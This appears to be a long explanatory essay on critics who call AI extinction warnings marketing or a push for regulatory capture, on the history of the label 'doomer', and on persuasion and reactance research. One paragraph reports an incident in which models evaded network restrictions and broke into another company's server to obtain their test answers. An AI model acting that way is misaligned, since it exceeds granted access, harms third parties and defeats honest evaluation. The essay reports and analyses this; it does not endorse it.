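*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the mildest version of the charge. Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real but argues that an alarming warning can also work as advertising, "intentional or not". He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars. He thinks the enormous cost of AI will pay off only if people adopt it throughout their lives, which they will do only if they believe it is good enough to "kill us all".

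Serazio's own research fits poorly with this last claim. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials promote AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. So when the companies pay to reach ordinary customers, they leave out extinction. A warning might still impress investors, but they are a different audience with different reasons to buy.

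*The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) is more about how the builders justify themselves. Richard Seymour, a left-wing writer, asks why anyone would build something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. "The risk is the justification", he answers. The builders reason that if conscientious people don't build it with constraints, "the evil ones" will build it without them. He finds this reasoning in 2015, when OpenAI was founded partly to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. He also says that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt Anthropic's valuation, which he puts at $965 billion.

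Seymour says he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. Jacobin had first published the essay two days earlier under a blunter headline, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), with a summary in which insiders who warn of extinction "mean that their own work is maximally important". If they are sincere, they mean that AI may kill people. An investor may draw a conclusion from the warning about the company's value, but then the investor's own inference makes the warning work as a sales pitch.

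Besides questioning the motive behind the warning, Seymour argues that a language model has no goals of its own, only regular outputs that researchers find it convenient to describe as goals. His main example is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. OpenAI had relaxed its models' restrictions to test their hacking skills. The models worked out that a Hugging Face server held the solutions to their test, got round the limits on their network access and broke in. Seymour concludes that they did as instructed and that "nothing went rogue". This is less reassuring than he intends, because the models attacked another company to get the answers to a test. People who fear AI worry about systems that pursue an assigned task by means nobody wanted, and such a system could do harm without having any inner life.

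The British science writer Philip Ball puts less weight on money and more on prestige. His October 2026 Prospect article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He thinks these men "now seem to believe this myth themselves", and that journalists then treat insiders as the only people who could know. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that she should have asked how Hinton knew. But he also lists earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. Their warnings make it hard to accept the article's subheading, which calls the danger a story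 "imposed by the AI industry itself".

Jones (2026) makes the angriest case in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of the campaign group Pull the Plug. He complains that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen, and that Hubinger's explanation, self-improving AI, has no evidence behind it. He also criticises reporters for repeating round numbers without asking for evidence. Yet he sees a serious risk that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he wants AI regulated. He objects to the warnings partly because he expects exaggeration to make people ignore these risks.

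The suspicion predates Coxon's thread, and none of these writers was reacting only to him. Four months before his resignation, *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) made the same complaint about Anthropic's talk of an "intelligence explosion".

### The cartel version

Critics on the American right usually accuse AI companies of wanting government protection. David Strom, a columnist at the conservative site HotAir, makes this case in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped Doesn't Mean That It Can't Be Dangerous* (2026). He argues that the leading companies are heading for financial ruin and are frightening the public into accepting an industry cartel that would be "too big to fail". He adds that Democrats would help in exchange for influence over what AI systems tell people. He calls this "the COVID playbook", in which terrified people accept measures they would normally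 refuse.

Regulation can protect large companies by imposing fixed costs that are harder for small ones to bear. If, hypothetically, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40 percent for a start-up with $50 million. Economists and politicians call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage in this way.

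The other way is through permission to cooperate. If rival AI companies agreed to slow down together, they would be agreeing to supply less. Antitrust law generally forbids such agreements because companies can use them to keep prices high, so a coordinated slowdown might need an exemption. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". The legal problem is real, though, and companies that sincerely feared a race to disaster could ask for the same exemption as companies that wanted a cartel, so the request doesn't reveal their motives. The terms of the agreement would be better evidence. A pause in training more powerful models, with outside inspectors, would do less to keep prices high than an agreement that limited sales of existing models or stopped new firms from entering the market.

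The fear of a cartel extends beyond the right. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), Matt Stoller, who comes from the anti-monopoly movement, worries that the people building AI will decide how they are governed. One remedy is a regulator the companies don't control, which would be unlikely to satisfy Strom.

Some conservative writers who suspect a plot also think AI is dangerous. Strom lists fraud, cyberattacks, weapons development and economic disruption among the real dangers. The Daily Wire called the September episode "an op" but said people should take the concerns seriously.

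### Where the critics contradict each other

The critics disagree about whether anyone is lying. The Daily Wire and Strom describe a deliberate operation, while Seymour and Ball think the insiders believe what they say. David Karpf, a sceptic who studies technology and politics, agrees with Seymour and Ball. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that the warnings aren't just marketing, but that the insiders' belief gives nobody else a reason to share it. He points out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a largely online community that grew up around discussions of reasoning and AI. He doubts the judgement of this close-knit group, so proof that its members have no money at stake wouldn't reassure him.

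Seymour and Strom also disagree about the companies' finances. Seymour describes the warnings as accompanying a rapidly rising valuation, while Strom describes companies that need a rescue. Both could be partly right, since a company can attract investors while losing a lot of money. But a company raising money wants investors to be confident, whereas one seeking a rescue wants politicians to think it can't survive alone.

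The sharpest conflict is over regulation. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the talk of doomsday a misdirection from the deadlier problem that America's public interest regulators no longer function. If Bode is right, Strom's cartel would have trouble getting anyone to enforce it. Talk of doomsday would also be a strange way for the companies to draw attention away from regulation, since Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread.

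People can dislike the AI industry without believing that AI warnings are publicity for it. Eight days before running Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely treated existential risks from AI as real and argued that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power. In The Nation, another left-wing magazine, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

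### Replies to the charge

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, responds to most of these theories. He distinguishes the claims that companies are hyping their products, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want to capture their regulators. He calls all three "clearly false". His arguments are good against some of them but not others.

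He points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the idea of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. This history rules out the theory that companies invented the danger to raise money. It also weakens Strom's argument, because people who held a belief before they had investors can't have adopted it to rescue those investors. But it is consistent with Seymour's argument, which depends on the fears being old enough to have justified founding OpenAI. It is also compatible with Serazio's, since an old and sincere belief may still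 be useful advertising.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no company to promote. Alexander cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Others gave up a financial stake, as Coxon did with his unvested equity. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

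The survey is the best evidence against a corporate plot. It also weakens Karpf's point, since researchers who publish at large AI conferences are a much wider group than the Rationalists. They aren't wholly disinterested, because their careers benefit when people think AI is important. Ball could still ask what a computer scientist knows about how a civilisation might end. The survey shows that the belief is common outside the companies, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

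Frightening people can also hurt AI companies' business. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described AI executives' bleak forecasts, mostly about jobs and social disruption, as effective for fundraising but "a scary pitch to consumers". An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters found that fewer viewed AI positively (26 percent) than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Several chief executives privately told Axios they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who has also attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", complained that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

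This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the warnings attract ordinary customers, but it does little to answer the claim about investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by Seymour's figure its value had more than doubled by September. The warnings clearly didn't prevent that rise, though they didn't necessarily cause it.

Alexander thinks the plot described by the cartel theory would be "incredibly dumb", but the strength of this objection depends on how likely a severe crackdown is. Suppose that warnings give a company a 20 percent chance of favourable rules that raise its value by 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance of a ban that destroys 90 percent of it. The expected change in value is (0.20 × 10) − (0.05 × 90) = −2.5 percent, so the company should expect to lose from the plot. If the chance of a ban is only 1 percent, the expected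 change is +1.1 percent, a gain. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The executives' private nervousness suggests that they don't consider a ban far-fetched, which is some evidence against a calculated plan.

Some of what insiders said was also poor advertising for their own company. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, Fortune reported. A company asking governments to trust it with a dangerous technology would not want him to say this.

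The remaining reply is that a speaker's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Jones and The Daily Wire accept this point when they suspect the companies' motives but still take some of the dangers seriously. The reply defeats any argument that a warning must be false because the companies profit from it, but not the more modest position that listeners shouldn't believe a warning merely because someone with a stake in it issued it.

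None of these replies rebuts the charge that the warnings are a distraction. They concern the motives and history of the people giving the warnings, but talk of extinction could still leave audiences less concerned about pollution or faked nude images.

### What people do when they sense a persuasive motive

Critics can be wrong about the industry's motives and still influence how other people hear the next warning. In their 1994 work on persuasion knowledge, Friestad and Wright proposed that people who recognise a persuader's strategy may disengage and think worse of the persuader, as well as discounting the message. Jones describes the state of mind well. When someone announces a new catastrophe, he writes, he has no idea "whether it's actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner". (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

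Psychologists have studied a simple form of this by telling people in advance that a message is meant to persuade them. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published experiments on forewarning in 1979, and William Benoit published a meta-analysis of forewarning studies in 1998. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites both works for the finding that forewarned people are less persuaded and less willing to engage. Each article about the "extinction pitch" may forewarn its readers in the same way.

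Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch then tested whether people react badly to the mere prospect of persuasion. They recruited 1,800 people in Britain in February 2026 and another 1,800 in the United States in March. Each participant first named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact people. A random half read that the campaign aimed to inform people, and the rest read that it aimed to persuade them. The researchers also varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to people, but no participant received an actual argument.

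Participants judged the persuasive approach more harshly on almost every measure. The researchers call the difference a persuasion penalty. In points on a seven-point scale, it came to:

| Effect of a persuasive aim, compared with an informational one | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 |
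| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Freedom threat rose by about half a standard deviation in both countries, which is large for a change of a few words. The organisation's reputation fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Although people resented the attempt to persuade them, their willingness to take part fell by only about 0.1, and in the American sample the drop could have been chance.

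The chatbot itself made the contact less acceptable and lowered opinions of the organisation by about half a point in both countries. Its effects on reputation and on avoiding future contact were larger among people who already saw AI as risky. A group campaigning against dangerous AI would therefore be better off not using chatbots to reach its most likely supporters.

The experiment supports the idea that people dislike visible attempts at persuasion, but its setup only loosely resembles AI catastrophe warnings. Participants imagined an opponent challenging a view they cared about deeply (average importance was above 6 out of 7), while many people who hear that AI could kill everyone have no settled view to defend. The campaigns also stated their aim openly, and people may react more strongly when they think they have uncovered a hidden commercial motive. The experiment did not measure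 anyone's opinion on the issue after a real message, so the penalty is not evidence of a boomerang effect.

### Warnings from inside a company

An insider's warning is persuasive when it seems to go against the insider's interest. Most employees don't announce that their employer's product may kill people, so when one does, the obvious explanation is that the employee believes it. The warning becomes less persuasive if listeners decide that the employer welcomes it.

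Some simple probability shows how much depends on this. When a listener hears a warning, they should update as follows:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. The listener believes insiders would speak out half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it weren't, because they would lose their jobs over a false alarm. A warning is then five times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. A more suspicious listener starts from the same 10 percent but thinks insiders would speak out 40 percent of the time even without a danger, because alarm helps to sell shares. A warning is then only 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real, and hearing one raises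 this listener's estimate to only about 12 percent.

The two listeners heard the same words and disagree only about incentives, so it matters a great deal to both sides whether Anthropic welcomed Hubinger's statement. Fortune presents the support for Coxon from Hubinger and his colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton as one of the things that set the episode apart from earlier warnings. Seymour describes the statement as "officially sanctioned, even approved", and so treats it as company communication rather than a damaging admission. The speaker's position also matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued, Axios reported, that a company with good safeguards should reach the most powerful AI before less careful rivals do. He raises money to do that, so a warning from him is easy to hear as a pitch. Listeners who distrust Amodei have less reason to distrust Coxon, who had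 resigned.

Giving up money makes a lie less likely, but Coxon could be sincere and mistaken. If his colleagues all learned their fears from the same few people, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. Coxon's assurance that "This is not a marketing stunt", which Serazio quotes, may have prompted some readers to suspect one.

Suspicion should normally lead people to dismiss a warning, not to become less worried. If a listener thinks insiders would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and their estimate stays at 10 percent. To become less worried, they would have to think insiders are more likely to warn when there is no danger. Strom's theory could lead them to think this. If companies talk about extinction because their products are failing and they need a rescue, each new alarm is a sign that AI is weaker than people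 think. A warning could reassure someone who believed that, without making them feel any anger or pressure.

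## The label "doomer" and what it does

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for a person who thinks AI may cause human extinction. People can use it to dismiss a speaker without saying what is wrong with the warning, whereas critics who call an AI catastrophe warning a sales pitch at least give an objection. The word is older than the debate about AI, and its meaning has shifted.

### From oil forums to OpenAI

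By 2008 people were using "doomer" on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would begin to decline permanently. Many people on these forums expected society to collapse afterwards. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, used his website to advise readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Some on the forums had not despaired, including Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers and told them to "adopt a positive attitude".

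In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who smokes, wears a dark beanie and has stopped trying. Like other caricatures with names modelled on "boomer", he was meant to mock a group. The word reached climate politics in 2019, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to prevent climate catastrophe. Some people who agreed called themselves climate doomers. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked such "doomist framing" because he thought it led to the same inaction as denial.

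In climate politics, people who wanted action used "doomer" against people who thought it was too late. In AI, the people labelled doomers are usually asking governments to act, while the people using the label often want governments to do less.

The AI meaning of "doomer" spread alongside effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds describes followers who shared opponents but disagreed about much else. Some believed humanity had a duty, grounded in the laws of physics, to spread intelligence through the universe, while others just disliked regulation.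 After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many AI developers raised their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity, which gave accelerationists more people to call doomers. In 2023 Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* criticized the mass media for making "AI Doomerism" mainstream.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some people blamed "doomers" before anyone outside knew the board's reasons. Eight hours after the dismissal Christian Lewis, an AI entrepreneur, called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo", and Verdon wrote that "No one will trust doomers ever again". But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the board was mainly worried that Altman was putting himself beyond its supervision.

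### Three meanings in one word

People in the AI debate use "doomer" for at least three beliefs, and each takes different evidence to refute.

| Belief | Example estimate | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is plausible | 10 percent | Evidence that the chance is negligible |
| Extinction is likely | 80 percent | Evidence that humanity will probably survive |
| Extinction is inevitable | 100 percent | One realistic way to survive |

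*Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) defines a doomer as someone with a high p(doom), meaning they think an AI catastrophe is likely. But people also apply the word to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio simply for treating extinction as a serious possibility. Fortune (January 2026) used it more loosely still, describing the "so-called AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That could include someone who only expects mass unemployment.

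Suppose a critic says, "The doomers are wrong. We can regulate AI, test it and switch off systems that misbehave, so nothing about our future is settled." That is a good argument against inevitability, but it doesn't refute the 10 percent estimate. Someone who holds that estimate already thinks humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, perhaps for the reasons the critic gives, and may also be campaigning for the regulation the critic is counting on. Because both beliefs are labeled "doomer", an audience can think the critic has answered both.

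David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar move in August 2025 when he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main evidence, as summarised in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), was that several strong models were competing, so the fear of a single model dominating everything looked far-fetched. This counts against one forecast of how a catastrophe might happen, but not against a warning like Coxon's, in which the race between companies is part of the danger. Sacks added that the situation could change.

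Even the most pessimistic campaigners seldom hold the third belief. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional statement. If we ignore other routes to extinction, the calculation is:

chance of extinction = chance someone builds superintelligence × chance of extinction if they do

Someone who sees a 60 percent chance that anyone builds advanced AI, and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, puts the overall risk at 57 percent. If a treaty cut the chance of anyone building it to 10 percent, the overall risk would fall to 9.5 percent. This person is almost certain that building it would end in catastrophe, but still thinks the outcome depends on what governments do. The climate doomers whom Mann criticised thought governments could no longer change the outcome.

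### Sacks and the billion dollars

In November 2025 Sacks wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had created Americans' distrust of AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, a difference he blamed on "propaganda money".

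The donors and their money are real, and journalists have good reason to report how few donors there are. But the billion dollars went to studying or reducing existential risk, which includes technical research, so it wasn't an advertising budget. China and the United States also differ in many ways besides their AI charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg the best reply when he said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the risk the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation's message test fits this, since extinction ranked last among the public's fears about AI. If donors had bought American opinion, one would expect it to rank near the top.

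By April 2026 some AI safety groups were paying to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online creators to devote 60 percent of their posts during the program to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British group, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. But payment didn't guarantee agreement. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

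Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump also backed super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These groups called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, had started his own super PAC.

### The attack at Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it, then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Court filings quote his written warnings of "impending extinction", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Fortune (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in a headline, the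 same label given to Hinton.

OpenAI's formal statement did not blame anyone's opinions. The company told KRDO that "a robust debating of ideas" was part of a healthy democracy and that violence had no place in it, whichever side a person was on. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, went further in an interview with the San Francisco Standard, saying that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his remarks at length. Lehane described one extreme that promises everybody a life of leisure by the beach and another, "the doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

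The Philadelphia Inquirer reported this as Lehane blaming doomers for the attack, which is a natural reading, though he never says so directly in the quoted passages. He also told the AI industry to explain its benefits better. His description of doomers is odd. People who fear that AI will escape human control have a dark view of AI, or of the companies building it, and many want to stop it because they value humanity.

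Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives had themselves been doomers when it suited them. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". If frightening talk makes a speaker partly responsible for violence, Lehane would have to hold his own chief executive partly responsible too. Angelo also links the public's hostility with electricity bills, child safety and executives' forecasts about jobs. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots into the home of a city councilman who supported a data centre and left a sign reading "no data centers", a grievance that has little to do with extinction.

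Attention turned to PauseAI because Moreno-Gama had posted in its public chat forum. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said that he had joined the forum about two years earlier and written 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Fortune (2026) reported that one of his posts, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

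PauseAI accused some commentators of using the attack to discredit peaceful campaigning. It argued that without organised movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but the group gave no evidence for it, and the man accused of the attack had had access to its forum for two years. Lehane's claim is no better supported. One man's actions can't show how warnings affect the millions of other people who hear them, and a warning that moves someone to violence may still be true.

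The courts have not settled what happened or why. In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges. On 8 July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now in treatment.

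Five months after the attack, Lehane himself called for safety laws, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national requirements based on what AI systems can do. He can hold that position and still dislike doomers, but it shows that the label is a poor guide to which policies the two sides disagree on.

### The quarrel over the word

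People who object to "doomer" say that outsiders imposed it. Few of the people it describes call themselves doomers, and it sounds like "boomer", which is used to dismiss older people. Critics also argue that the label turns an estimate into an identity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent can lower it to 10 percent after reading a good argument, but it is harder to stop being a doomer, particularly once the other side has a name too. One critic of the word had assumed it meant a p(doom) above 80 percent, then asked people at a party and heard several different definitions. Others say the vagueness helps people who want to reduce a whole argument to one word so that it can be ignored.

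Defenders of the label reply that the movement needs a short name and hasn't supplied one. "AI safety" now also covers work on more immediate problems, and Yudkowsky dropped it for "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on. "AI pessimist" would also include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry who are scathing about extinction warnings. One defender offered to switch once the people the label describes agreed on another name.

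Some people use the word without hostility. Staff at some AI safety organisations in Berkeley use it among themselves as shorthand. According to Waite, Emmett Shear wrote "I'm a doomer" in August 2023, three months before he briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, and said he was basically an accelerationist about everything except building human-level AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces sympathetic interviews with Hinton, Bengio and others.

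The defenders have a point about the missing name, but that justifies using "doomer" mainly in conversations where everybody knows what it means. A headline writer has room for "people who fear extinction from AI". Friendly use doesn't remove the ambiguity either, since Shear's readers couldn't tell from the word alone whether he thought extinction was plausible or certain.

### Symptom or tactic

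Calling someone a doomer could be source derogation, an attack on a speaker through which people may restore a threatened freedom. It could also be a political tactic aimed at undecided third parties, such as voters, officials and young engineers.

A podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, used for a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. That stigma makes it plausible that an engineer would keep quiet about extinction without changing their mind about it. The same summary suggests that technical safety research has suffered less, partly because famous scientists such as Hinton have raised the alarm.

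If people use the label "doomer" out of reactance, they should use it more after a forceful warning than after a mild one, even in private, and they should report anger and a sense that their freedom is threatened. If they use it as a tactic, they should use it in speeches and advertisements but not in private, whether the warning was forceful or polite. Researchers could test the two explanations by randomly giving people a mild or a forceful warning, then asking them to describe its author either anonymously or in a post that others will read.

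Sacks's use of the word looks mostly tactical. He was addressing the public, had policies to defend, and applied the word to a network of donors and charities rather than to a single irritating message. Lewis's post on the night of Altman's dismissal looks more like anger, though he published it to his followers. One person can have both motives, and a word that begins as an insult can become useful to a campaign. Whatever the motive, a label used in anger may put off bystanders as much as one a consultant chose.

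People may also derogate those who make them feel morally judged. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Julia Minson and Benoît Monin (2012) asked meat eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent offered something negative. The more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. A second study varied only the order of the questions, and participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. This is not quite reactance, because participants were protecting their self-image rather than a threatened freedom.

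Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something similar happened in AI. He told Dodds that he saw accelerationism as a response to effective altruists' moral judgement, and as "a balm" for well-paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs. Hendrycks is on one side of this dispute, but people who build AI for a living do have more reason than ordinary listeners to feel accused when they hear that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives.

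### Experiments on labels and stereotypes

The best-known evidence that a reputation can damage a cause is *The ironic impact of activists* (2013), by the psychologist Nadia Bashir and colleagues. They first asked people to describe typical feminists and environmentalists, and got answers such as "man-hating" and "tree-hugger". In a later experiment, about 140 Americans read the same article urging them to live more sustainably. Its author was described as a stereotypical environmentalist who held rallies outside chemical laboratories, as an environmentalist who raised money through social events, or with no mention of activism. Readers were less willing to live more sustainably when the author fitted the stereotype, apparently because they didn't want to associate with that kind of person.

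If "doomer" brings to mind an equally unappealing person, the label could weaken a warning in the same way. But Bashir and colleagues changed what readers knew about the author's conduct as well as the author's label, so their result is more relevant to whether campaigners should hold rallies than to what opponents call those campaigners.

A closer test of a dismissive label found no effect. In Michael Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), 150 people judged how likely various claims were, and calling the claims "conspiracy theories" rather than "ideas" made no difference to their ratings. In a second experiment, 802 people read an invented news story about political corruption. They believed the allegations about as much whether the story called them "corruption allegations" or a "conspiracy theory". With roughly 400 people per version, the experiment would have had about an 80 percent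 chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely. Wood had expected the label to reduce belief, and suggested that films may have made conspiracy theories glamorous or that people now use the phrase too loosely for it to have that effect.

Both explanations might apply to "doomer", which people also use loosely and sometimes proudly. But Wood's participants judged claims, while "doomer" describes a person, and Bashir's results suggest that readers care what sort of person they are agreeing with.

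No experiment on "doomer" itself seems to have been published. In a simple one, researchers would show people the same warning attributed to an "AI researcher", an "AI doomer" or an author with no description, and measure how credible they find it and how concerned they are about AI. Researchers should also ask whether participants would repeat the warning to a colleague under their own name. If the label works mainly by lowering status, it could leave people's concern unchanged and still stop them from talking about it.

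## Does forceful language cause resistance, and what reduces it?

The experiments on labels changed what readers knew about a message's author. Reactance researchers have more often kept the author the same and compared mild language with forceful language, which commands or leaves no room for disagreement, such as "you must" or "there is no other option". Forceful language fairly reliably makes people feel pushed, but it has much less effect on their opinions. In one large study, people were more willing to do something after being ordered to than after receiving no message.

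### One experiment, step by step

*Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages* (Miller, Lane and colleagues, 2007) tested three features of health messages: how controlling the language was, how concrete it was, and whether the message restored readers' freedom to choose. *Examining the use of forceful language when designing exercise persuasive messages for adults* (Quick and Considine, 2008) tested forceful wording on 247 members of a fitness centre, because earlier tests had used college students. *You Must Stay at Home!* (Krpan and Dolan, 2021) cites both experiments as evidence that people find commanding health messages less persuasive and are less inclined to follow them.

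*Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports a similar experiment. In April 2021 the researchers recruited 190 mostly young Americans who had not finished their COVID-19 vaccinations. Each participant saw a mock Twitter post from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The mild version read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." The forceful one read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" Half the posts also contained a joke. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, the threat to their freedom, their anger, their negative thoughts and their attitude to the vaccines.

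The forceful post scored 3.97 for felt threat and the mild one 3.09. The researchers then estimated each step separately:

- Among people who saw no joke, the forceful wording raised felt threat by 0.94 points.
- Each extra point of felt threat went with a reactance score 0.47 higher.
- Each extra point of reactance went with an attitude to the vaccines 0.54 points lower.

Multiplying the steps gives the damage that the command did by way of reactance:

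0.94 × 0.47 × (−0.54) = −0.24 points

The command raised felt threat by 0.94 points, or 0.64 standard deviations (SD = 1.48). Attitudes fell by only 0.24 points, or 0.17 standard deviations (SD = 1.41), about a quarter as much. The average attitude in the whole sample was 5.98 out of 7, so a loss of this size would still leave a typical participant strongly in favour of the vaccines.

### What the meta-analyses add

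The estimate of −0.24 comes from only 190 participants, so its margin of error is wide (95 percent interval from −0.48 to −0.08). Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give more precise estimates.

In 2013 the communication scholar Stephen Rains combined 20 studies with 4,942 participants. Krpan and Dolan cite his finding that people typically experience reactance as anger, and that this anger contributes to the unwanted effects. Yu-kai Chou, who designs gamified products, reports the correlations with attitude from this meta-analysis as .20 for anger and .16 for negative thoughts, leaving out the direction. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 or −1 that they move together perfectly.)

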